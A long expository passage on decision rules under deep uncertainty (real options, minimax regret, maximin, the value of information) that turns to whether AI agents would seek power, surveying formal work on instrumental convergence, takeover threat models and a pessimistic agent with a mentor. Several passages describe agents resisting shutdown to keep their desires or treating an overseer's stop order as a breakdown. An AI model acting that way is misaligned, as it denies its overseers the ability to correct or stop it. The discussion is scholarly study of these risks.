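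Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck applied similar reasoning to business investment in 1994. Their approach, known as real options, compares an opportunity to invest with a financial option, which gives its owner the right but not the duty to buy a share at a set price. Suppose a factory costs 1,000 and would earn 100 this year. From next year it would earn either 150 or 50 a year forever, with equal chances, and the interest rate is 10 per cent. Building now has an expected profit of 100 + 100 ÷ 0.1 − 1,000 = 100. If the firm waits a year, it builds only if earnings rise, for a profit of 150 + 1,500 − 1,000 = 650. The expected profit from waiting is half of that, or about 295 when discounted by a year. The firm should therefore wait, although building now would be profitable on average.

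The result depends on the firm being unable to get its money back. If it could sell the factory for 1,000 after a year, building now would be worth about 305, slightly more than waiting. Fisher showed that in simple cases this option value equals the one for wild land, though other economists have since argued that the two can differ for more complicated investments.

In 1979 David Kreps asked what an observer could infer from a preference for flexibility. A diner booking a table for next week, for example, might prefer a restaurant that serves fish and steak to one that serves only fish or only steak. Kreps proved that under two conditions, such a person acts as if they had a list of possible future tastes and valued a menu by adding up the utility of the best dish for each taste. The conditions are that adding dishes never makes a menu worse, and that if adding some dishes to a menu makes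 no difference, adding them to a longer version of that menu makes none either. An observer cannot work out a unique set of probabilities from these choices, so a preference for flexibility does not show that an agent has definite odds in mind. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (Tarsney, 2025) includes keeping one's options open among the goals that researchers have proposed as useful for almost any agent.

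### Build now, wait or never build

In this invented example, building now yields 60 in good conditions and −40 in bad ones, and never building yields 0. Waiting reveals the conditions but subtracts 10 from the payoff. An agent that waits builds only if conditions are good, so it ends with 60 − 10 = 50 in good conditions and −10 in bad ones. Each regret in the table is the best possible payoff in those conditions (60 in good, 0 in bad) minus the payoff of the chosen strategy.

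| | Good conditions | Bad conditions | Worst payoff | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Build now | 60 | −40 | −40 | 40 |
| Wait | 50 | −10 | −10 | 10 |
| Never build | 0 | 0 | 0 | 60 |

If p is the chance of good conditions, the expected payoffs are:

build now = 60p − 40(1 − p) = 100p − 40

wait = 50p − 10(1 − p) = 60p − 10

never build = 0

Waiting is better than never building when 60p > 10, which means p > 1/6. Building now is better than waiting when 100p − 40 > 60p − 10, which means p > 3/4. An agent that maximises expected value therefore waits when p is between 1/6 and 3/4, and builds immediately when p is higher.

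A minimax-regret agent waits whatever p is, because waiting limits its largest regret to 10. A maximin agent never builds, and it also refuses to pay for the option to wait, because waiting could leave it with −10 while doing nothing guarantees 0. It would refuse at any price above zero, much as Savage's maximin planner ignored the test of the ladder.

Robust satisficing does not clearly favour waiting either. If the agent requires a payoff of at least 0, never building meets the requirement in both futures. If it requires at least 20, building now and waiting each meet it in one future. Waiting is never the only top-ranked option, whatever the requirement, because options are ranked by the number of futures in which they meet it. Reducing a loss from 40 to 10 changes that number only if the requirement lies between the two losses, and then never building meets it too.

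The rules also differ in the most an agent would pay to wait. Before subtracting its cost, waiting adds 60p to the expected payoff when p is below 0.4, and 40(1 − p) when it is above. This gain is at most 24, at p = 0.4, so an agent that maximises expected value would never pay more than 24, whatever its estimate of p. A minimax-regret agent would pay up to 40. At a price of 30, waiting would gain 30 in good conditions and lose 30 in bad ones. Building with a probability of 60 per cent and otherwise doing nothing would gain 36 in good conditions and lose 24 in bad ones on average, which is better in both. Minimax regret can therefore lead an agent to overpay for information, unless it can randomise or build part of the project, in which case it would also pay at most 24.

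Maximin agents will pay for flexibility when doing nothing is dangerous. Suppose good conditions are those in which a town needs a new reservoir, and going without one would then yield −30 instead of 0. Waiting would then have the best worst case, and a maximin agent would pay up to 30 to wait.

### A dam that engineers could raise later

The same trade-offs appear in plans for a dam on the Mwache river near Mombasa, Kenya. Climate models consistently project that the area will get warmer, but they differ on whether it will get wetter or drier. Researchers compared a small dam holding 80 million cubic metres of water, a large one holding 120 million, and a small one that engineers could later raise to the larger size.

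They divided the century into 20-year periods. For each change in temperature and rainfall that might occur in one period, they calculated how planners should revise their forecast for the next. They then found the decisions with the lowest expected cost, counting each cubic metre of unmet demand as a loss of $15, and simulated 1,000 possible climates. In one version, they doubled the assumed demand, and planners had to choose the size of a desalination plant that would support a large dam.

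| Daily demand (cubic metres) | Future costs discounted? | Most frequent choice |
|---|---|---|
| 150,000 | yes | flexible dam, in 90% of simulations |
| 150,000 | no | large dam, in 80% |
| 300,000 | no | flexible desalination plant, in over 80% |

A flexible dam was not usually worthwhile when future costs counted as much as present ones. The large dam provided 50 per cent more capacity for 30 per cent more money, while capacity added later cost 50 per cent more per cubic metre. Discounting future costs favoured the flexible dam because postponed spending then counted for less. Desalination plants have smaller economies of scale, so flexibility was worthwhile for them even without discounting.

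In all three versions, planners expanded the flexible dam in no more than 10 per cent of simulations. The option was still valuable in the versions that favoured it because it protected against a severe shortage. With discounting, the small dam was cheaper than the large one in about 70 per cent of simulations but much more expensive in the rest, and the flexible dam avoided most of that extra cost.

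The researchers also compared the dams in dry, moderate and wet climates without assigning probabilities to the climates. The largest regret was $77 million for the small dam, $19 million for the large one and $4 million for the flexible one, so a minimax-regret planner would choose the flexible dam. A maximin planner, who wants the lowest worst-case cost, would give up the option to expand and build the large dam immediately. The large dam cost the same in every climate, and if water ran short, raising the flexible dam later was more expensive.

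The expected-cost results rely on probabilities from 21 climate simulations, all of which assume high emissions. The researchers treated the climate models as independent, although some share components. Planners who distrust those probabilities can still use the regret figures, but these depend on which three climates the researchers chose.

### When free information helps

In these examples, the agent gives something up by waiting. The statistician I. J. Good proved in 1967 that if information is free, an agent that maximises expected utility never does worse on average by getting it before deciding. The proof uses the same inequality as option value. An agent that learns first can choose the best action for each possible finding, so its average result is at least as good as that of any single action chosen in advance.

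*Can free evidence be bad?* (Bradley and Steele, 2016) illustrates this with two urns, one containing only black marbles and the other only white. A coin toss selects an urn, and somebody draws a marble from it. A bet on black wins 3 or loses 1, so without more information its expected value is 0.5 × 3 − 0.5 × 1 = 1. An agent that first learns which urn was selected bets only if it is the black urn, which raises the expected value to 0.5 × 3 = 1.5.

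Information counts as free only if learning it leaves the payoffs unchanged. Someone about to read *Murder on the Orient Express* can reasonably refuse to hear who did it, because knowing would spoil the book. The theorem concerns averages, so a particular piece of news can still be unwelcome. *The value of cost-free uncertain evidence* (2021) extends the theorem to some evidence that is itself uncertain, which is useful to planners whose monitoring gives unclear signals.

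The agent also has to know what it has learned. In *The Value of Evidence in Decision-Making*, Ye describes an unmarked clock whose single hand points in one of four directions, numbered 1 to 4. A glance rules out only the direction opposite the hand. The agent can bet on an odd or an even number, and it wins 40 cents or loses 60. If the hand points to 1, the glance leaves 4, 1 and 2. Two of these are even, so the agent bets on even and loses. It loses in the same way wherever the hand points, so it would do better not to look. If it knew which direction it had ruled out, it could work out where the hand was, but it can't see well enough to know that.

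### Paying not to know

Agents without single probabilities can have a reason to avoid information even when they understand it perfectly. In Bradley and Steele's next example, the two urns hold 10 marbles each, with 10 black and 10 white in total, but the agent has no idea how the colours are divided between the urns. Before it learns anything, the chance of drawing black is exactly 50 per cent, because any shortage of black in one urn means a surplus in the other. The bet is again worth 1.

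If the agent learns that the marble came from the first urn, the chance of black could be anything from zero to 100 per cent. Philosophers call this dilation, because the evidence has widened the range of probabilities. Learning that it came from the second urn would have the same effect. Under maxmin expected utility, the agent now values the bet at −1, its lowest expected payoff, and refuses it. The agent can foresee this, so it would pay up to 1 not to find out which urn the marble came from.

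Bradley and Steele also imagine the agent as a committee whose members each have definite probabilities. By Good's theorem, every member would want the information if they were making the later decision alone. But they know that the committee will follow its most pessimistic member, and that whichever urn it turns out to be, some member will think the bet is bad, so they agree not to get the information. A town council that expects to be deadlocked after a new sea-level study could have a similar reason not to commission it.

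Widening ranges are one cause of this problem. More generally, a plan can look best in advance and worse after the news arrives. In Daniel Ellsberg's 1961 thought experiment, for example, an urn holds 120 balls, 40 black and the rest red or yellow in unknown proportions. Many people would rather bet on black than on red, but on "red or yellow" than on "black or yellow", because they prefer known odds. No single assignment of probabilities fits both choices, but maxmin expected utility does.

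With a prize of 10, betting on "red or yellow" is worth 10 × 80/120 = 6.67, and betting on "black or yellow" is worth at least 3.33. Suppose the agent wins on yellow in any case and must choose whether red or black also wins. If it has to choose before the draw, it picks red. If it first learns whether the ball is yellow, it switches to black when the ball is not yellow, because the chance of black is then at least one third, while the chance of red could be zero. Judged from the start, the information lowers the value of the agent's position from 6.67 to 3.33, so the agent would pay up to the difference to avoid it.

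Al-Najjar and Weinstein (2009), in *The Ambiguity Aversion Literature*, argue that most economists would consider such behaviour absurd or irrational, and that it casts doubt on the view that Ellsberg's choices are rational. An agent could avoid switching by keeping to its original plan, but they think this leads to another absurdity. Suppose it can pay in advance for a prize on yellow. Its best plan for when the ball is not yellow is to bet on red if it paid and on black if it didn't. Once it knows that the ball is not yellow, the yellow prize is irrelevant, but its choice still depends on whether it paid. In an earlier version, *The Subjective Approach to Ambiguity* (2008), they say their criticism does not cover minimax regret.

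### Keeping to a plan

Siniscalchi, in *Two out of three ain't bad*, replies that the agent is paying for commitment. If it could commit itself to red, learning whether the ball is yellow would do it no harm. It refuses the information because it expects to act on it in a way that it now thinks is wrong. Bradley and Steele compare this with Odysseus, who had himself tied to the mast because he knew what he would do when he heard the sirens.

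Siniscalchi argues that no theory of choice can allow every attitude to unknown odds while also having agents carry out their original plans and ignore options and outcomes that are no longer possible. An expected-utility maximiser does the last two because its attitude to unknown odds is so restricted. In Siniscalchi's view, which property to give up is partly a matter of taste, and Al-Najjar and Weinstein have presented their own taste as a standard of rationality. This is a fair reply to the charge of irrationality, but the agent still pays for ignorance when an expected-utility maximiser would not.

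Another response is resolute choice, which means choosing the best overall plan at the start and following it even if a different action later looks better. Ye argues that more information never hurts a resolute agent, because it makes more plans available. For example, people with a weather forecast that is 90 per cent reliable can carry an umbrella on 90 per cent of rainy days and only 10 per cent of dry ones, which no plan based on an 80 per cent reliable forecast achieves. They can also match the results of the worse forecast by sometimes ignoring the better one at random.

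Ye does not claim that rational agents must be resolute, and philosophers disagree about whether they should be. A resolute agent has to do something it no longer thinks best, which is hard to justify if its new judgement takes account of everything it knows. Ye's argument also requires that an option which is acceptable on a long list remain acceptable when other options are removed. Minimax regret does not meet this requirement, as the storm barrier example showed.

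Bradley and Steele prefer a more permissive rule. The agent rejects an option only if some other option is better under every probability the agent allows. They prove that this rule always permits getting free information, so it never requires the agent to choose ignorance. But it can also permit paying to avoid information. In the mixed-urns example, the agent may pay as much as 1.4 to avoid information about a bet worth only 1.

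For an institution, commitment may be the most practical answer, because laws and contracts can bind later decision-makers more firmly than a resolution binds one person. A precise trigger in an adaptive plan is a commitment of this kind if later officials cannot easily change it. The agent facing Ellsberg's urn could also commit itself by paying somebody to remove black from its later choices. It would pay up to 3.33 for the shorter menu, which violates Kreps's condition that a longer menu is never worse.

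## Does a preference for robust positions amount to seeking power?

An agent that gives something up to keep its choices open wants to be able to succeed whatever happens. Whether this is the same as wanting power depends on what "power" means. In *Robustness and Resource Control*, the philosophers Levinstein and Rushing (2023) distinguish three meanings and ask which kind of power an advanced AI would seek.

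### Three meanings of power

Resource-control power is the ability to allocate or withhold things that matter to other people, and to direct what those people do. Presidents, central banks and the heads of large companies have it. Owning all the iron on Earth would give someone this kind of power over humanity, but owning one of Jupiter's moons would not.

Goal-robust power means being in a position to achieve one's own fixed goal in many different circumstances. Levinstein and Rushing imagine two people on their way to an airport. Only one has money for a taxi if the bus breaks down, so that person has more power in this sense. Chess players can often work out the winning moves near the end of a game. Nobody can see that far ahead in the opening, so players try to control the centre of the board, which helps against most moves an opponent might make.

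Goal-agnostic power means being in a position to achieve a wide range of goals, as judged by an observer who does not know what the agent wants. Money gives a lot of this power because most people can use money. The US presidency gives less than one might expect, because it would help somebody who wants to cut carbon emissions but hinder somebody who wants to play professional baseball or avoid reporters. Levinstein and Rushing think that most people would accept an easy $10 million, while many would avoid becoming president.

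Info-gap robustness and the count of successful futures in Robust Decision Making come close to measuring goal-robust power, so an agent that maximises either number is seeking goal-robust power almost by definition. It may not be seeking control over anyone else, however. For example, a town that halves its demand for water can survive a worse drought without controlling any more water or people.

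### What a distant goal requires

Levinstein and Rushing argue that agents with distant goals will generally seek goal-robust power, because they cannot foresee every step. For example, somebody who wants a career in technology may take a computer science degree, which would still be useful if Netflix went bankrupt or today's programming languages went out of fashion. Making a sandwich with bread and cheese already at home needs no such strategy. Levinstein and Rushing allow for exceptions, such as when a fragile plan offers a small chance of extreme success. The satisficer that needed 20 units and had to back a single project was in a similar position.

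To make a plan robust, an agent has to work backwards from its goal and find out what each route depends on. For a traveller, a bus and a taxi can both get stuck in traffic, while a train depends on the track. The traveller might try the train first, since a taxi would still be available if the train failed.

It is much less clear that this reasoning leads to resource-control power. Levinstein and Rushing consider an AI that wants to calculate as many digits of π as possible. Making sure that an economy capable of producing computer chips survives might be a more robust plan than seizing the chip factories, because factories need suppliers, engineers and new designs. On the other hand, an AI might regard people as a threat to its survival, or need large amounts of a material that they also need. Levinstein and Rushing are therefore agnostic. They personally estimate a 25 per cent chance that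 an advanced AI would pursue power in a way that threatened humanity's existence.

The chip example shows that an agent can want a secure supply without wanting to own the suppliers. It is still less reassuring than it looks, because an agent that wants an economy to last for centuries has an interest in what governments, investors and voters do. The agent might protect that interest by being a good customer, but it might instead try to direct their decisions, which counts as resource control under Levinstein and Rushing's own definition.

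### Do most goals favour keeping options open?

Instrumental convergence is the thesis that agents with very different goals would find the same means useful, including power. Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) gave this thesis a formal basis in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*. They model the world as a finite set of states. At each step the agent takes an action that leads to another state, and a reward function assigns each state a reward. The agent always takes the actions that earn the most reward over time. They define a state's power as how well the agent could do from that state onwards, averaged over many possible reward functions and excluding the reward for its current state.

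For example, suppose the agent can choose any of the n final states within reach and stay there, and each has a random reward between 0 and 1. The best reward then averages n ÷ (n + 1).

| Final states within reach | Average of the best reward | Gain from the last state added |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | – |
| 2 | 0.67 | 0.17 |
| 3 | 0.75 | 0.08 |
| 10 | 0.91 | 0.009 |
| 100 | 0.99 | 0.0001 |

More options mean more power in this sense, but each one adds less than the one before. If the agent lost 0.01 for every extra state, it would stop at nine states.

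Turner and colleagues' central theorem applies to any reward function, without assuming that rewards are random. They consider all the ways of rearranging the function's rewards among the states. Suppose one action leads to a set of possibilities that contains a copy of everything another action leads to, with different states in the same pattern. If the agent cannot reach those states in any other way, at least as many rearrangements favour the first action as favour the second. In Pac-Man, a player caught by a ghost is stuck on one final screen, while a player who survives can reach thousands of other situations. Most reward functions therefore favour staying alive, including many unrelated to the game's real scoring. If shutting down is one final state and there are ten others, a random reward function favours shutdown only one time in 11.

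These results cover agents that act optimally in a finite world they can fully observe. They apply most clearly when an agent faces an irreversible choice, and in some environments reaching a powerful state would take the agent out of its way under most reward functions. Turner and colleagues only conjecture that optimal agents would accumulate resources at the expense of others, and they say they do not yet understand formally when seeking power disempowers anyone else.

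*Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (Thorstad, 2026) objects to counting reward functions at all. Suppose designers replaced the single shutdown state with Dreamland, a large network of states that the agent could never leave and where it would do something harmless, such as counting sheep. If Dreamland were large enough, the same theorem would imply that most reward functions favour going there. With ten other final states and 90 ways to count sheep, a random reward function would favour Dreamland nine times out of ten. A real agent would presumably see that the 90 states were much the same. In that case, the number of states is a poor guide to what the agent will do, and it matters little that shutdown is only one state.

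Thorstad also doubts that rearranging an agent's values shows much about that particular agent. Suppose he values helping an old lady across the road at 1, and robbing, blackmailing and murdering her at −100, −150 and −500. Of the 24 ways to rearrange those values, 18 favour a crime, but this does not make Thorstad likely to commit one, because people do not get their values by random rearrangement. Turner and colleagues partly anticipate this objection, noting that designers usually try to specify a good reward function, though this may be difficult. Their theorem is therefore most informative about an agent whose goals nobody has managed to shape.

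### Power as a larger set of lotteries

Tarsney uses a more general model. A lottery is a list of outcomes with a probability for each, and an agent has more power when it can bring about a larger set of lotteries. He assumes that the agent maximises expected utility and that an observer knows almost nothing about its goals. The observer treats every outcome alike and rules out no set of preferences except indifference to everything.

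If one position offers every lottery that another offers and more, an agent with unknown goals is more likely to choose the first. If the first position also extends the choice in every direction, as extra money or energy might, the agent is practically certain to prefer it and would even accept some risk to reach it. Suppose there are three possible outcomes. In a weak position, the agent can give any one of them a 50 per cent chance and each of the others 25 per cent. In a strong position, it can give any one of them 80 per cent and each of the others 10 per cent. An agent that values one outcome at 1 and the others at 0 expects 0.5 in the weak position and 0.8 in the strong one, so it would try to reach the strong position even if the attempt had a 37 per cent chance of leaving it with 0. An agent that values two outcomes at 1 and the third at 0 expects 0.75 and 0.9, so it would accept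 only a risk below 17 per cent.

But most real choices trade some possibilities for others, and Tarsney proves that no complete ranking by power can predict what agents with unknown goals will do. His proof compares two abilities. With ten outcomes, the first lets the agent remove one and leaves the other nine equally likely. The second lets it make one outcome three times as likely as each of the others. The table shows the chance of a good result.

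| | One outcome is bad, nine are good | One outcome is good, nine are bad |
|---|---|---|
| Remove one outcome | 100% | 11% |
| Favour one outcome | 92% | 25% |

Whether an agent gains more power from protection against the one bad outcome or from a better chance of the one good outcome depends on how easy it is to please. Robust satisficers with modest requirements are easy to please, so they would mostly want protection, while an agent that is hard to please would want the better chance.

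The ranking problem nearly disappears for an agent that could gain absolute power, meaning the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty. No position is better for any goal, and nearly absolute power is almost as attractive. Tarsney's results are therefore more informative about an AI with a good chance of dominating everyone else than about one in a world like today's, where even the most powerful people are far from absolute power and pursuing it is risky.

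### Flexible plans and predictable plans

Gallow also imagines a superintelligent agent with random desires in *Instrumental Divergence*, but he finds much less support for the claim that it would seek resources. In his model, an observer who knows how much the agent wants one possible history of the world learns nothing about how much it wants another. He proves that, given any two plans, such an agent is equally likely to prefer either one. He finds three biases when the agent has three or more plans to choose from or chooses in stages.

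The first is towards plans that leave less to chance, at least if the desires follow a bell curve. A plan that leads to one history for certain could be wonderful or terrible for the agent. The expected utility of a plan that might lead to any of several histories is an average of their values, so it tends to be middling. With four equally likely histories, it varies only half as much across possible agents as it does with one certain history. The best plan on a list usually has an extreme expected utility, so it is more likely to be a predictable one.

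The second bias is towards having more choices later. Gallow describes a game that offers a different prize each day and ends when the agent takes one. With ten prizes, only one of the ten plans takes the first, so an agent with random desires would wait on the first day nine times out of ten. This bias can lead an agent to risk its life. If the safe option ended the game, and surviving a round of Russian roulette meant facing the same choice again, the agent would be more likely to play roulette, because more plans begin that way.

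The third bias, which appears in many decisions, is towards keeping the agent's present desires. Suppose the agent will later choose between prizes A and B, and new desires would make it choose A. If it now prefers B, it does better to keep its present desires, and if it now prefers A, changing them gains it nothing. Gallow accepts that such an agent might not let people shut it down to change its desires.

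The biases towards predictable plans and towards later choices can conflict, since a flexible plan is often hard to predict. Suppose a familiar route leads to a choice between two prizes, and an experimental route leads to a choice among three. If the agent is sure to get whichever prize it picks, the experimental route offers the best one 60 per cent of the time. But suppose each option on the experimental route is instead a gamble over so many prizes that its expected utility is always close to average. The experimental route is then best only when both familiar prizes are below average, which happens 25 per cent of the time.

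Readers of an earlier draft of *Instrumental Convergence?* disagreed about which bias would matter more. One described a world of a thousand numbers that the agent could change by 0.01 at a time, or by 0.1 after improving its technology. The reader argued that over a million steps, nearly all the best plans would begin with the improvement, even if any two complete plans were equally likely to be preferred. Gallow replied that power-seeking plans have an advantage because there are more of them and a disadvantage because they leave more to chance, and he did not know which effect is stronger. The reader is probably right about that world, where the improvement takes one step in a million and has predictable effects. Gallow's doubt is more reasonable about actual technology, whose effects are often surprising. Other readers objected that agents would value similar histories similarly, which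 the model rules out.

Gallow also warns against confusing "more likely" with "likely". People asked to pick a number up to a billion are more likely to say 500,000,000 than 456,034, but they are very unlikely to say either.

### Do the results hold under maximin or minimax regret?

All three models assume agents that maximise expected value. The rest of this part is an inference from the definitions of the other rules, not a set of published theorems.

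When an agent knows exactly where each action leads, maximin and minimax regret both choose the option with the best outcome, because each option has only one possible outcome and choosing the best one leaves no regret. The preference for keeping more final states within reach therefore holds under both rules in the parts of Turner and colleagues' model that involve no chance, as does the preference for waiting in Gallow's game with ten prizes.

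Tarsney's result is weaker under maximin, which judges each choice by its worst possible outcome. If an agent can commit to a plan, extra options cannot lower the payoff it can guarantee itself, but they may not raise it either. In the example with three outcomes, the worst outcome is possible in both the weak position and the strong one, so a maximin agent would gain nothing by moving from the weak position to the strong one. It would value absolute power or the ability to remove an outcome, since either could rule out the worst one.

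Minimax-regret agents prefer one position to another if the first allows them to do better in every future. In other cases, the rule may not produce a stable ranking by power. Tarsney assumes an agent that ranks positions the same way whatever else is available, but a minimax-regret agent's ranking of two positions can change when a third becomes available.

The bias towards predictable plans is stronger under maximin. Suppose one plan yields a certain prize, and another yields one of four different prizes depending on the future. Gallow's agent is equally likely to prefer either plan, and by symmetry so is a minimax-regret agent. A maximin agent compares the certain prize with the worst of the four, so it chooses the certain prize unless that is the worst of all five. With random desires, it chooses the certain prize 80 per cent of the time. Now suppose the agent can either take the certain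 prize or wait and then choose among three uncertain plans, each with its own four prizes. If the desires follow a bell curve and each plan's prizes are equally likely, an expected-utility agent waits about 65 per cent of the time, but a maximin agent waits only about 34 per cent of the time. In this case, maximin favours the certain prize over keeping options open.

The rules also differ on whether to gamble on gaining power. In this invented example, the agent does not know which of two futures it faces.

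| | An attempt would succeed | An attempt would fail |
|---|---|---|
| Attempt to gain control | 100 | −20 |
| Do nothing | 10 | 10 |

An expected-utility agent makes the attempt if it thinks the chance of success is above 25 per cent, while a maximin agent never does. A minimax-regret agent that must choose one or the other makes the attempt, because its regret would be 90 if it missed the opportunity and only 30 if it tried and failed. But if doing nothing could leave the agent with −50 in the second future, perhaps because a rival would destroy it, the maximin agent would make the attempt too. How an agent sees its present position can therefore matter as much as its decision rule.

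### From useful to pursued

Even if power would be useful for nearly every goal, an agent might not pursue it. Thorstad separates three claims that are often confused. The first is that certain things, such as power, would help achieve a wide range of goals. The second is that a wide range of intelligent agents would be likely to pursue those things. The third is that they would pursue them so far that success would permanently and catastrophically disempower humanity. Arguments for existential risk need the third claim, but many support only the first.

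Money would help Thorstad with many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law. Most people want to be paid each month, far fewer would rob a bank, and hardly anyone tries to rule the world. An AI whose goals differed slightly from what its designers intended might be similar. If it valued people drinking green tea a little too much, it would be misaligned, but it would not necessarily be willing to disempower anyone to make them drink more of it.

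Thorstad adds that language models already understand moral limits. When he asked GPT-4o to imagine being a superintelligent computer told to cure cancer as fast as possible, it refused to give everyone tumours to speed up the research. This shows that the model could recognise the problem, but it is weak evidence about what a more capable agent would do, because a model gives up nothing by describing the right choice in a conversation.

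The bank example depends on Thorstad having other values, and the decision rules for deep uncertainty do not supply any. A robust satisficer whose only criterion for success is making enough paperclips has no such values. Thorstad is right that an agent won't necessarily pursue something just because it is useful, but the more narrowly designers define success, the fewer reasons the agent has to hold back.

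The philosopher Joe Carlsmith describes what else must be true before an AI "goes rogue", by which he means seeking power in harmful ways that nobody intended. The AI must be able to make plans, act on them consistently, and recognise ways of gaining power. It must also care about results in the world over a long enough period. An AI with ten minutes to finish a coding task might find extra computers useful, but it would have no time to hack into them.

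The agent's incentives must also favour going rogue overall. Carlsmith compares the agent's best rogue option with its best alternative. The comparison depends on how much the agent wants what power would bring, how likely it is to succeed, how bad failure would be, how strongly it objects to what it would have to do, and how satisfied it would be otherwise. An employee who considers hacking her company's payment system may want the money but also dislike stealing, fear prison and enjoy her job. Societies prevent crime partly by making it difficult and partly by teaching children that it is wrong, and Carlsmith thinks AI developers should likewise work on both the options and the motives of their systems.

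These obstacles shrink if an AI can take over easily and in many ways. It no longer has to worry about failure, and it can probably find a route that its scruples do not forbid. Even a slight benefit from having control could then be enough to motivate a takeover. This fits Tarsney's finding that instrumental convergence is most predictive when near-absolute power is within reach. Carlsmith thinks people may well avoid putting any single AI in this position, but he is less hopeful about avoiding a situation in which many AIs together could disempower humanity if they chose to.

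### When a robust position becomes power over others

Four questions help show whether a robust position gives its holder power over other people. Do others lose what the holder gains? Can the holder undo the step? Did the people affected, or their representatives, authorise it? Does the demand for more ever stop?

One person's power does not always reduce another's. Tarsney gives the example of friends ordering a pizza who all like mushrooms and green peppers, and who are all so meek that they would accept any suggestion, so each has absolute power over the toppings. Power becomes at least partly competitive when people want different things and will not give way.

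| | Do others lose? | Can the holder undo it? | Who authorised it? | Does the demand stop? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A town's cash reserve | Usually very little | Yes, by spending it | The elected council | Yes, at a set target |
| Land reserved for Thames defences | Yes, landowners and possible residents | Partly | Public authorities | Yes, if officials release land they do not need |
| A broad military force | Yes, rivals become less secure | Partly | Only its own government | Only if a budget limits it |

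A cash reserve usually gives its owner goal-robust power and little else. If the council saves enough to hire four pumps in a flood, and there are 40 for hire in the region, 36 remain for other towns. If it instead paid in advance for all 40 to guard against any number of breakdowns, its motive would be the same, but it would decide which other towns got pumps. A reserve therefore gives its owner power over others when it is large compared with the supply of something they also need.

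Reserving land for London's future flood defences already gives the authorities some control over its owners, who would not get back the years they had lost if the limits on building were later lifted. This is resource-control power under Levinstein and Rushing's definition, but it differs from the kind that worries people about AI because public bodies hold it for a stated purpose and people can challenge their decisions. The demand for land also has a natural end, because officials will know which land they need once they choose a design for the Barrier. That would no longer be true if they kept all of it in case they changed their minds.

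A military force built for many kinds of war does worst on these questions. A government can use it to threaten people without fighting, and Levinstein and Rushing point out that someone who could become king is already powerful, though less so than a reigning king. The country's legislature can approve the force's budget, but the people it could attack have no vote. The government could disband the force later, but that would not make rivals give up the weapons they had bought in response. As in capabilities-based planning generally, only a budget limits the demand for more capabilities, and the rivals' new weapons may increase that demand.

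These examples also show that the questions measure different things. Reserving land deprives others of something with authority and within limits, while privately hoarding pumps might deprive them of more without any authority. Authorisation does not remove the power, but it gives people a way to object to how the holder uses it.

### The case for each answer

Those who answer yes can point out that much of the future's uncertainty comes from other people, who compete for resources, refuse permission and change their minds. Levinstein and Rushing write that, in the limit, goal-robust power means getting what you want "come what may". Nobody could stop an agent with that much power. The agent would not need to be hostile or have a grand ambition. Bostrom's paperclip maker, for example, wanted more assurance even for a modest goal. Precautions against accidents can also work against people.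 A backup that keeps a system running after a flood may also keep it running after its owner tries to turn it off. The agent has no reason to ask the four questions itself unless its goal or its designers give it one.

Those who answer no can argue that controlling others is often a poor way to become robust, because it creates enemies and so adds futures in which the plan fails. Agents can also become more secure by needing less, using several suppliers, or keeping agreements so that others will help them. In the formal models, "power" covers anything that leaves more options open, including the taxi fare in the airport example. If saving money and taking a degree both count as seeking power, calling a behavior power-seeking no longer shows that it is dangerous. The claim that such agents would take resources from people rests on a conjecture and on informal estimates, and Gallow's results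 show that flexibility is not a reliable guide even to self-preservation.

The second answer describes the planning methods more accurately, though the first is more useful as a warning about how somebody could misuse them. Whether a preference for robust positions amounts to seeking power depends largely on which events the agent treats as failures. A council can look for a flood plan that works however fast the sea rises, or for one that works whatever the next council decides. The calculations would be the same, but in the second case the council would be protecting its plan from other people's choices. Adaptive planners already do this mildly when they write a trigger that later officials cannot easily change.

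The same applies to a machine that controls a town's pumps. If it treats an engineer's order to stop as a breakdown, making it more robust also makes it harder for the engineer to stop. But if it is required to keep the pumps running unless the engineer says otherwise, it can prepare for power cuts, floods and broken parts without gaining any power over her.

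## What happens when AI agents are built on worst-case or regret rules?

Designers can decide what an agent treats as a failure, and some researchers have also built worst-case or regret rules into how an agent chooses or learns. One design gives the agent a reason to avoid doing anything unprecedented. Another makes it better at reaching its goal in unfamiliar conditions, which is reassuring only if the goal is right. But the same rules can lead an agent to resist its overseers if it treats what they might do as a worse risk than failure.

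### A pessimist with a mentor

*Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) describes an agent that learns from rewards and plans for the worst case among its plausible world-models, which are theories of what would follow from each action. The agent gives every model a probability and updates it as evidence arrives. If its designers set its pessimism at 95 per cent, it takes the most probable models, one by one, until their combined probability exceeds 95 per cent. It then finds each plan's lowest expected reward across those models and follows the plan for which that figure is highest.

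Such an agent would rarely try anything new, so Cohen and Hutter give it a mentor, who may be a person or a program known to be safe. The agent lets the mentor act when it thinks the mentor might earn much more than its own pessimistic estimate, or when all its own plans look worthless in the worst case.

With enough pessimism, the agent will probably never be the first to cause an event that has not happened before. The designers do not have to define the event or even think of it. The proof uses a "twin" of the true world-model, which matches it exactly until the event happens and then predicts zero reward forever. No evidence can distinguish the two beforehand, so the agent cannot rule the twin out. If the twin is among the models it considers, any plan that causes the event immediately has a worst case of zero. The agent then picks a different plan or asks the mentor. The guarantee is:

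probability that the agent never causes the event first ≥ 1 − (1 − β) ÷ w

β is the level of pessimism and w is the probability the agent gives the twin at the start. If w is 0.001, a pessimism of 95 per cent guarantees nothing, because the right-hand side is below zero. The designers would need 99.999 per cent to be 99 per cent sure. They could improve on this by letting the mentor take every action for a while first, so that the agent learned more about the true world.

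This bears on instrumental convergence. Cohen and Hutter prove that, with the same probability, an unprecedented event has no value to the agent as a means to reward. If nobody has seized a power station in the agent's experience, it would see no value in seizing one. But the proof applies equally to good and bad events, so the agent would avoid an unprecedented cure as well as an unprecedented disaster, unless the mentor caused it first.

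In the long run, the agent earns at least as much reward as its mentor and asks for help less and less often. It can also learn to act differently from the mentor. In one example, the mentor tosses a fair coin to choose between an action worth 1 and an action worth 0.5, and the agent learns to choose the better action more than half the time.

The agent has major drawbacks. Nobody could run it in full except with a very simple set of models, and the result that it eventually earns as much as the mentor sets no limit on how long that takes. The true world also has to be among the agent's models. Most importantly, the agent does not protect against a disaster the mentor causes. Cohen and Hutter also cite experiments from 2003 in which a more extreme form of pessimism did more harm than good.

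### Training against the largest regret

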